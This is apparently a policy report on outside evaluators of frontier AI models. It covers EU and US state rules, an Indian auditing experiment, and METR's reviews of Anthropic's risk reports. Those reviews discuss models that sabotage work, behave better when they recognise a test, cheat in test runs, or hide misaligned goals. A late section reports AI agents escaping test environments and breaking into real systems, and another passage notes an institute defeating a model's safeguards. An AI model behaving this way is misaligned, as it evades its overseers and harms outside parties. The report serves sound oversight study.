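The Code bans only "legal or technical" retaliation against evaluators, such as suing them or cutting off their access. It does not stop a signatory that dislikes a report from hiring someone else next time, which may be the more serious threat to a firm that depends on repeat business. Pre-release evaluators are the most exposed, because the signatory appoints them separately for each assessment.

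The published selection criteria make it easier to notice when a signatory turns away a qualified critic, but they are similarly limited because they apply only to access after release. Signatories may also set stricter criteria for the least safeguarded version of a model, which is the most useful for measuring what a determined attacker could do.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain none of these terms.

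#### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is considering embedded evaluation, which the European Commission describes as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission has called for proposals ahead of a workshop in January 2027, and points to existing ones from the AI Evaluator Forum, the research organisation GovAI and the evaluator Apollo Research.

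An embedded evaluator could read incident records and see how staff use an unreleased model, which a four-week test would miss. But someone who spends a year among a company's employees may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. The Commission therefore asks about rotating individual evaluators and about cooling-off periods, which would make evaluators wait before taking certain jobs. The Code has no specific rule on either. The Commission also asks what embedded evaluators should be free to publish, including what access the provider refused them.

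### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 factories. They left about half under the usual system. For the rest, they changed several things:

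- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it the most.

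Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the reformed system. This suggests that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest individuals, caused the false reports, which certification had not prevented.

#### How far the result carries over

An AI evaluator that a developer selects and pays has the same incentive. A damaging report may please the regulator, but the developer decides whether to hire the evaluator again. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that professional standing alone will keep evaluators honest.

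The effect is unlikely to be the same size in AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors filed routine reports that few people read, whereas some AI evaluators publish under their own names and rely on a reputation for independence. A slanted AI evaluation may also be harder to detect. A second engineer can check an emissions reading against a legal limit, but two honest teams can disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. An evaluator could therefore favour its client without falsifying anything, for example by putting less effort into drawing out the model's abilities.

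Random assignment would also achieve less with so few evaluators. If only three organisations can test for biological risk, each will assess the same developers repeatedly, whoever makes the assignment. The researchers also changed assignment, payment and checking together, so their results do not show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

Repeat measurement may be the easiest of the changes to adopt. The Code already requires evaluations to be reproducible, and signatories must supply a large enough random sample of a test's inputs and outputs if the AI Office asks. The Office could have a second team rescore that sample. This would catch misreported results, but someone would have to run new tests on the model to find out whether the first team had tried hard enough.

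New York has a partial precedent for central payment. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act divides the running costs of the state's new office among large frontier developers, according to the New York State Senate text. A similar levy could fund evaluators, so that none depended on the company it was testing. The legislature would probably have to extend the current levy, which covers only the cost of administering the act.

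### Accreditation by a regulator

A regulator can also limit the choice to evaluators it has approved, as New York's S. 10373 would do for compliance auditors from 2029. Accreditation excludes evaluators who are incompetent or have obvious conflicts of interest, and those who are accredited risk losing that status if they write careless reports. But developers still award the contracts, and competing for their business can bias even accredited evaluators. In Gujarat, certified auditors chosen and paid by the industrial plants they audited often underreported the plants' pollution.

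The AI Office's scores could become a mild form of accreditation if the Office published them, because a signatory that chose a low-scoring evaluator would expect questions about that choice. Unpublished scores would affect only how much the Office trusted each report.

### Experts whom the Commission appoints

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU rather than the developer chooses the assessor. The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself, after consulting the AI Board of member state representatives, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

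*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can select experts by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, using the EU's procurement procedures, or issuing an open call, from which it may draw up a standing list.

#### A stricter test of independence

These experts must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one under evaluation. This is one of the conditions in *Article 68* of the Act, along with expertise and the ability to work diligently and accurately. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must take into account:

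- shared ownership, management, staff or resources
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission

The evaluator that shares an investor with a developer would find it harder to qualify here than under the Code, because shared ownership is an express factor. An evaluator funded by a rival would also find it harder. Each expert must also declare their interests. The provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

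Applying the 12-month factor strictly would leave mainly academics and government staff, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often tested them for developers. The Code's requirement for external assessment gives them more of that work. But the European Commission only has to take recent contracts with developers into account, so it could still appoint a firm that had tested a different company's model.

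#### Stronger access

Experts working under Article 92 can get far more access than the Code guarantees. The Commission may demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also order the provider to switch off logging of the experts' activity. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. Under the Code, an evaluator that considers its access inadequate can complain to the signatory or decline the work, but it cannot compel the signatory to provide more.

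#### No known use so far

The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and its only known use of them has been to request information from providers. Four months without an Article 92 evaluation is weak evidence that it is reluctant to conduct one, because the AI Office has to study the providers' answers before it can find them insufficient.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. The unit that supervises the most advanced models has 37 officials, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico. The Code's drafters had recommended 100. Outside experts could make up some of the difference. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel without a call, and the panel has 60 experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The European Commission's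 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel met on 23 November. Even so, 60 experts with other jobs could not test every new flagship model for four risks. Article 92 is better suited to checking a few doubtful cases, and developers will go on choosing the evaluators for the rest.

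## Whether outside assessors judge the risk estimates

None of the three instruments requires anyone outside the company to judge the developer's risk estimate. Under the EU Code, external evaluators test the model, and the signatory itself then estimates the probability and severity of harm. California and New York leave it to the developer whether to ask outsiders to assess its estimate. Anthropic has voluntarily invited such reviews, which show that risk reviewers can find things testers would not look for.

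### Where the Code places outsiders

The Code splits the analysis of each systemic risk into several tasks. One is model evaluation, which must follow Appendix 3 and therefore normally involves external evaluators. For the later tasks, the Code names only the signatory, which models the path to harm (Measure 3.3), estimates the risk (Measure 3.4) and decides whether it is acceptable (Measure 4.1). The signatory must use state-of-the-art methods for the modelling and the estimate, but no outsider has to check either.

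Outsiders can still supply facts for the estimate. Measure 3.1 lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather background information, so a signatory might ask a terrorism researcher how many groups have tried to build a certain weapon. The researcher might not learn how the signatory used the answer. The signatory could also read the literature instead of interviewing anyone.

External evaluators cannot easily comment on the risk estimate unless the signatory invites them to. The estimate has to take their results into account, so they have usually finished their work before it exists. The Code provides for them to receive information about the model and past test results, but not the signatory's risk model.

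Under Measure 7.2(3), a signatory must explain in its Model Report whether and how external evaluators' input informed its decision to proceed. It could comply by writing that it included the evaluators' result in its calculation, without asking them whether it had used the result properly. For other outsiders, including a risk reviewer who ran no tests, it has to report only whether their input informed the decision, not how. A signatory must justify going without external evaluators, but it doesn't have to justify going without a risk reviewer.

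Measure 7.4(1) requires the signatory to include any available reports from its external evaluators in its Model Report. If an evaluator wrote that a "low" rating did not follow from its results, the AI Office would see the criticism, as long as the evaluator's confidentiality terms allowed it. But an evaluator can write a complete report without mentioning the estimate. The measure makes clear that including a report does not mean the signatory endorses it. There is no matching statement that the evaluator does not endorse the signatory's estimate, although a reader could easily assume that an evaluator named in a Model Report agrees with its conclusion.

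### An invented estimate

In an example with invented numbers, criminals make 200 attempts a year to shut down part of a power grid, and 0.1% succeed. That gives 0.2 expected successes a year, or one every five years. An external evaluator asks volunteers to attack a practice network with and without a new model, and finds that the model makes them 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The developer multiplies 0.2 by 1.5 and gets 0.3 successes a year. The model therefore adds 0.1 a year, or one successful attack per decade, and the developer rates the added risk "low".

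If the true number of attempts is 2,000, the model raises expected successes from 2 to 3 a year, an increase of 1.0 instead of 0.1. The evaluator would still find a factor of 1.5 and would have no reason to change its report.

If N is the number of attempts a year, p the success rate without the model and u the measured uplift, the model adds N × p × (u − 1) successes a year. The evaluator measured only u, and the developer supplied N, p and some assumptions that do not appear in the formula.

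| Input | Value | Source | Checked by the external evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | Developer's reading of crime data | No |
| Success rate without the model | 0.1% | Developer's reading of past attacks | No |
| Uplift on the practice network | 1.5 times | Evaluator's experiment | Yes |
| Uplift in real attacks | Same as on the practice network | Developer's assumption | No |
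| Share of attackers who use the model | All | Developer's assumption | No |
| Effect of the model on the number of attempts | None | Developer's assumption | No |
| Damage per successful attack | Not yet included | Developer's estimate | No |

Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high, and others make it too low. If only one attacker in five used the model, it would add 0.02 successes a year. If the model encouraged people who would not otherwise have tried, and attempts rose from 200 to 300, there would be 0.45 successes a year, 0.25 of them added by the model.

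An error by the evaluator would matter less in this case. If a more skilful team had measured an uplift of 2 instead of 1.5, the estimate of successes added by the model would double to 0.2 a year, whereas the wrong number of attempts changed it tenfold. For other risks, the evaluator's error could matter more, for example if police records gave a reliable count of attempts but the uplift study had only a dozen volunteers.

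The problem remains if a signatory defines its risk tiers by capabilities alone, as the Code allows. Suppose it requires stronger safeguards only for a model that at least doubles attackers' success rate. The evaluator can establish that the model, which multiplies the rate by 1.5, falls below this threshold. But whether 2 is a sensible threshold depends on how many people attempt these attacks. A model just below it adds almost 0.2 successes a year if there are 200 attempts and almost 2 if there are 2,000. The signatory must justify the threshold in its framework, but again no outsider has to review that justification.

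### Whether assurance or the AI Office fills the gap

Under Measure 8.1, a signatory needs external assurance only "as appropriate", and that assurance concerns whether its processes are adequate. An assurance provider might confirm that the signatory has a sensible procedure for estimating the number of attacks, using several sources and recording the uncertainty. The signatory could follow that procedure and still estimate 200 attacks when the correct number is 2,000. A provider that tested the procedure by recalculating a few estimates would come close to reviewing the risk itself, but the Code does not call for this. The assurance goes to the signatory's board or a similar body.

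Under Measure 8.1, a signatory is presumed to comply if, among other things, it gives responsibility for monitoring risk, including conducting risk assessments, to an executive who does not run research or products. This internal safeguard somewhat reduces the pressure on the person in charge of the estimate, but that person still works for a company that wants to release the model.

The AI Office comes closer to filling the gap. It receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The report contains the risk estimates and their justification, results of the risk modelling, assumptions about how people will use the model, and the conditions under which the case for acceptability would no longer hold. In the invented case, an official could see the figure of 200 attempts and ask where it came from. The signatory must also keep track of the key decisions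 in its assessment so it can show them to the Office on request.

But the Code does not require the AI Office to approve an estimate, or even comment on it, before release. The Model Report may arrive only after the release, and the Office has too few staff to rework every estimate in detail. An evaluation under Article 92 covers the model, so it might measure the 1.5 again without checking the 200. The Office also reads the report as a regulator, and a wrong estimate is not in itself a breach of the Code if the signatory used state-of-the-art methods and the right information. The Office may therefore doubt a figure but have no grounds to penalise the signatory for it.

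### What the state laws permit

The state laws' phrase "assess the potential for catastrophic risks" is broader than the Code's wording because it can cover judging a risk estimate as well as testing a model. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading, since it covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, and it is hard to decide whether a risk is material without considering its probability.

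This breadth has little practical effect. The laws probably do not require a developer to use any outside assessor, let alone one who reviews risk estimates. They also do not expressly require an estimate of probability, so an assessor might have only a statement that the model stayed below a capability threshold to review.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to publish an assessor's conclusion. Suppose a reviewer decides that a risk the developer rated "low" should be "moderate". If the developer's framework provides for such a review, the developer probably has to summarise the results in its transparency report. Otherwise, it may not have to mention the review, because the clause on outside parties in the New York State Senate text covers only "third-party evaluators".

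In either case the developer writes the summary and does not have to attach the review. If the reviewer disagreed with the developer's risk estimate, the developer could not claim otherwise, because that would be a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But if the review fell outside the developer's framework, the developer could probably publish its own "low" rating without disclosing the disagreement.

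### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has published three reviews of risk conclusions that Anthropic reached about its own models. The first concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic argued this risk was very low but not negligible for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Anthropic gave METR all the text redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. An internal team reviewed the same draft, and Anthropic made further edits in response to the reviews (Anthropic, 2025).

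#### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic examined eight routes to sabotage, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also drew on its own tests of the model. For each of Anthropic's main claims, METR graded the information and the reasoning separately from whether it agreed with the claim.

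METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections to the case for it. The first was that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios to check how the model behaves. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, and Anthropic had not analysed this in depth. The second was that Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the misbehaviour METR knew about. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

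METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic said none of them believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR ended up "uncertain" about one of the four claims the report rested on, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

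In private answers to METR, Anthropic disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than reported, which slightly reduced METR's worry about it. But the flaws also made METR think it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review. In its updated review, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic should explain more clearly which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. The risk rating stayed the same. METR published a review of each version and advises readers to use the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it (METR, 2026).

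#### Automated research

METR's third review, from May 2026, covered one section of a broader Anthropic risk report dated February. In that section, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support that conclusion. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. The survey described the capabilities as ones that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. Anthropic then questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk.

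METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up dangerous research enormously.

The review corrected one factual claim, Anthropic's statement that no survey participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the 16 participants had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct this in the public version. An external evaluator testing Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to look at the survey.

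METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It relied partly on its own testing and partly on the fact that the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Public use without major incidents had also made METR more confident in its sabotage review. A reviewer who had to report before release would not have evidence from public use, so some pre-release reviews might reasonably end in disagreement even when the model is safe.

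#### Limits of these reviews

METR depended on what Anthropic shared. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had received only summaries of those conversations. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. It vetoed neither, although METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

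METR reviewed only part of the February report, leaving out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic later took a more serious view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter). A risk reviewer might have missed the gap too, because reviewers tend to take a report's description of the safeguards as given. An outsider who tested the filter or checked whether it was running as promised would have had a better chance of finding it.

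In August 2026 Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to an outside review. The new rating covers later models, so it does not show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6.

### Anthropic's policy on future reviews

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, provides for outside review of its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic describes this as an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures for such reviews exist. In the version of July 2026, a review is compulsory in two situations:

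- The report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge the conclusion.
- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in the company's governance structure, asks for a review.

The first situation is rare by design. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. Anthropic gave the Trust its power in April (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and thinks it should next time.

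Anthropic's rules on who may review are stricter in some ways than the Code's rules on evaluators. The Code's test is whether an evaluator depends on the signatory. Under Anthropic's policy, depending entirely on "Anthropic and similar companies" for success also counts against a reviewer, which would apply to a firm whose only income is fees from five developers. Individual reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

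Reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions and must say whether it gives enough information, whether its reasoning is strong, and which key claims they disagree with. They may publish anything not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. The policy does not mention a veto like the one in the pilot reviews.

Under Anthropic's normal timetable, the outside review comes too late to affect the first decision. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The outside reviewers receive it within a week of that point and have 30 days to comment. Many of the models the report covers will already be in public use. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, but has not promised to. It also does not have to change a rating if a reviewer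 disagrees.

The promise may also be hard to enforce. Anthropic writes in the policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so skipping a compulsory review would probably break the law only if the separate framework contained the same promise. For now, the risk reports add transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

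### Should the law require such reviews?

A developer benefits from a low estimate because it both decides whether the risk is acceptable and earns the revenue from a release. In the invented case, a developer that wanted a low figure could accept the evaluator's 1.5 and, without being dishonest, choose the lower of two plausible figures for the number of attacks. Anthropic's survey shows how ordinary choices of wording and follow-up can skew the evidence, even at a company that then invites an outsider to criticise the result.

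Developers also have reasons to be accurate, because a catastrophe would ruin them and regulators can question their figures. But other people would suffer most of the damage, and a company under pressure to release may give too little weight to an event that will probably not happen that year. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, which is more than any of the three instruments requires.

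#### Weak methods

A reasonable objection is that nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities well. There are few or no past disasters to count, so a reviewer might only replace the developer's guess with another. TechNet's complaint about subjective audits is much stronger when applied to these estimates.

METR's reviews suggest a partial answer. METR asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, without offering a rival figure. That question often has a clear answer. For example, a survey whose lowest option is "below 50%" cannot show that a chance is very low. In the power grid case, a reviewer could point out that the developer had used a single source, or that the result changes tenfold if the source is wrong, without knowing the true number of attacks.

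This answer is a better argument for requiring developers to obtain a reviewer's opinion than for requiring the reviewer's agreement before a model is released. Under an agreement rule, the choice of reviewer could decide whether a model can be released, and developers would look for lenient reviewers. Lawmakers would also have to specify what counts as agreement. METR endorsed the "very low" risk estimate and called the evidence for it inadequate in the same document, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have met such a rule.

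The Code allows developers to state risk estimates in words such as "very low". A developer and a reviewer can both accept that phrase when one means a chance of one in a thousand and the other means one in a million. A reviewer can test a number or a range much more strictly, so a duty to have estimates reviewed would work better alongside a duty to state them in figures where possible.

#### Blurred responsibility

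If an outsider approves the estimate, the developer may feel less responsible for it, and its staff may check their work less carefully because someone else will look at it. After an accident, the developer and the outsider could blame each other. The Code avoids this by letting only the signatory decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside review does not have to shift responsibility away from the developer. When an auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts, the directors remain responsible for them. A developer could similarly publish the reviewer's opinion with a written reply and then make its own decision. The harder problem is that a reviewer who helps improve the draft ends up judging some of its own advice. METR limits this problem by publishing a review of the original version, so readers can see what the developer argued before any corrections.

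#### Time and expertise

METR took about a month to review the sabotage report and about two months to review the research section. By the time METR published the second review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered. A two-month wait before every release would burden developers and might encourage them to rush reviewers.

Much of an estimate does not depend on the new model, though. In the power grid case, a reviewer could examine the number of attacks, the usual success rate and the method of calculation once a year. Only the uplift would need to be measured again before each release, and the Code already provides for external evaluators to do this. This approach would not work if the new model created a route to harm that the method left out, so someone would still have to check for that each time.

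Few organisations could review a whole assessment. METR lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so it did not investigate Anthropic's claim that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. Under its policy, Anthropic may divide a report among several specialists. Each specialist could then judge one risk properly, but nobody outside the company would judge the overall conclusion unless one of the specialists was also asked to read the whole report.

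## What developers have disclosed about outside assessors

Outside assessors tested at least three of the most capable models of 2026, but the public record rarely shows how long they had or which risks no outsider examined. OpenAI's framework allows such testing but does not commit the company to it. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let assessors work inside their companies, which the EU Code of Practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require.

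### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In it, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". That input "may include" independent evaluations, stress tests of safeguards for models near a new risk tier, and opinions for the internal group that advises on releases.

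Because the passage uses the word "may", OpenAI could comply with it and still release a model that no outsider had examined. The passage probably satisfies California's law. It is less likely to satisfy New York's, which will require a description "in detail" from January 2027. OpenAI gives some purposes and one occasion for outside input, but does not say who decides whether to seek it or on what grounds.

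The same sentence in OpenAI's framework understates what the company has to do in the EU. As a signatory to the Code, OpenAI needs external evaluators for each systemic risk of a new flagship model unless one of the Code's two exceptions applies. The full framework that the AI Office receives may also be firmer than the public summary.

OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code, which requires evaluations for this risk, including external ones. OpenAI writes that many of these risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, "rather than model evaluations before deployment", and that its approach is still at an early stage. It does not rule out running the evaluations, and the AI Office can check its Model Reports to see whether it has.

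OpenAI commits more firmly on security, stating without the qualifier "may" that internal and external assessments validate its security controls. It lists penetration tests and certification against an international standard. A compliance auditor could check this commitment, but it concerns theft and tampering, not what a model can do.

When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it explained that the framework serves SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The announcement lists the risks the framework covers but doesn't mention outside assessors. This is little evidence that the framework omits them, since SB 53 requires the framework itself to address them. Of the two documents, only the Responsible Scaling Policy is known to commit Anthropic to outside review of some risk reports.

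The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the frameworks that three other companies had in force in November 2025: version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. All three predate SB 53's entry into force. Because the law now requires large frontier developers to describe their approach to using third parties, these versions are a poor guide to what the companies currently promise.

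### Who examined the models of 2026

The table lists the framework wording alongside outside assessments from 2026. A dash means the point is unresolved, not that the company has done nothing.

| Developer | Framework on outside assessment | Assessor and model | What the assessor examined | Access and time | Before release? | Did the assessor publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Permits it ("may"); no binding promise | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Performance on software tasks | Final model, a "railfree" version and raw chains-of-thought; time not given | Yes | Yes, with OpenAI's approval |
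| OpenAI | As above | UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 | Cyber capabilities and safeguards | No full test of the final safeguards | Partly | — |
| Anthropic | Compliance framework: —; voluntary policy promises some reviews | METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | — | — | Yes | Yes, a summary |
| Google | — | METR, internal models | Misalignment risk from AI agents used inside the company | Most capable internal models, with raw chains-of-thought; four-week window | Not tied to a release | Yes, without needing approval |
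| Meta | — | METR, internal models | As for Google | As for Google | Not tied to a release | Yes, without needing approval |
| xAI | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Mistral | — | — | — | — | — | — |

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually well documented, mostly because the evaluator, METR, described its own working conditions. METR (2026) had a standard confidentiality agreement with OpenAI and lists what it received, including OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire. It also says that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post because METR had seen sensitive information.

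That approval is probably compatible with independence under the Code if OpenAI could only remove secrets, but not if it could also soften the findings. Readers cannot tell from the post which changes, if any, OpenAI asked for.

GPT-5.5 shows why it matters which version an outsider tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary testing agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute needed six hours of expert work to find a method that defeated all of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI says that it fixed the problem and that its own external testers confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so its evidence covers safeguards that customers never used.

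A developer that disclosed only that "the UK institute tested our safeguards" would have told the truth but left out the most useful fact. Under the state laws, a developer could probably publish that sentence as its summary of the evaluator's involvement, although an attorney general might call it misleading for omitting that fact.

Google and Meta appear in the table because they took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot exercise covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside the four companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing from the public report that was important to its conclusions. The pilot was voluntary and covered only this kind of risk, so it doesn't show whether outsiders tested Google's or Meta's models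 for help with biological weapons.

Anthropic has disclosed the most about outside judgements of its risk conclusions. METR has published five reviews of those conclusions. The latest two, published on 20 October and 5 November, cover two sections of the company's August 2026 risk report.

### How to read a gap in a public summary

A signatory's public summary may omit external evaluation that took place. If a European summary names a cyber evaluator but no biology evaluator, the signatory may have left an external biology evaluation out of the summary, relied on an exception, or broken the Code. The full Model Report would show which, but it goes only to the AI Office.

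Failure to mention outside evaluators is more informative in a large developer's transparency report under SB 53, because a developer that used none should say so. The omission would suggest that the developer had either breached the law or put the information in another document. OpenAI, for example, publishes details of its assessments in system cards (the technical reports that accompany a new model) as well as in the report the law requires.

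Internal models are the hardest to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risk of such models if no outsider can verify its account. It nonetheless considers the incentive to mislead weak, because regulators can compare written reports with later events. That argument is weaker when a company underestimates a risk but no visible incident follows, because nobody may ever go back to the old report.

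### What independent studies have measured

The results of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here mostly suggest that developers disclose little. The studies measure related things, but none measures how many frontier releases outsiders tested for each major risk.

The largest study, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), compiled 101,955 published benchmark results for 5,816 models from 30 organisations. Of 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party. Both the developer and an outsider reported results for 180 combinations. For these, developers filled in 0.0% of the basic fields needed to reproduce the result, and outsiders filled in 16.6%.

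By these numbers, readers can seldom compare a developer's result with anyone else's. The numbers don't measure how often outsiders test for catastrophic risk, because the study covers benchmark results in general and many dangerous-capability tests never produce a public score. The outsiders' 16.6% is also low, and an independent result that nobody can reproduce still depends heavily on trust in the evaluator.

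*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) examined third-party work on frontier models more directly, mainly through system cards and related publications. It found that reporting was inconsistent between developers and even within one developer. System cards often mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms and said little about their methods. Some cards named the evaluator, and some evaluators published further details themselves. The paper gives no count, but its finding fits the table above, where much of the detail about access comes from METR.

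*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' written promises, gave Anthropic's policy 90% for sharing results with relevant parties but 50% for replication by third parties, because Anthropic promised to release materials and seek expert input without requiring anyone to repeat the tests. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the scores still illustrate a common gap between sharing results and enabling others to check them.

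The Future of Life Institute has reviewers grade companies. Its 2025 index found that only three of seven firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. One reviewer complained of "minimal overall investment" in external evaluation. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers, and the institute credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

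The overall grades are less useful here because they combine testing with governance, transparency and other subjects. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first among nine companies with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral's F, for example, does not mean that it uses no outside evaluators.

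### The halt in external cyber testing

In summer 2026, testing caused harm outside the companies developing the models. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported on 30 July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity testing and reconsidered how to contain models under test, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). By 31 August it had resumed the testing with new controls.

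The halt was Anthropic's own decision, and it exposed a gap in the Code, because neither exception to Appendix 3.5 covers a company that suspends external testing because the tests are unsafe. A signatory that wanted to release a more capable model during such a halt would have to wait unless it had external cyber results for that model from before the halt. Waiting seems to fit the Code's purpose better, since a model is probably too risky to sell if it can't safely be given even to a careful evaluator.

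The incidents also make evaluators' security more important. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators now hold more confidential material than they did a year ago, so a more serious theft could do damage and give developers a good reason to restrict evaluators' access.

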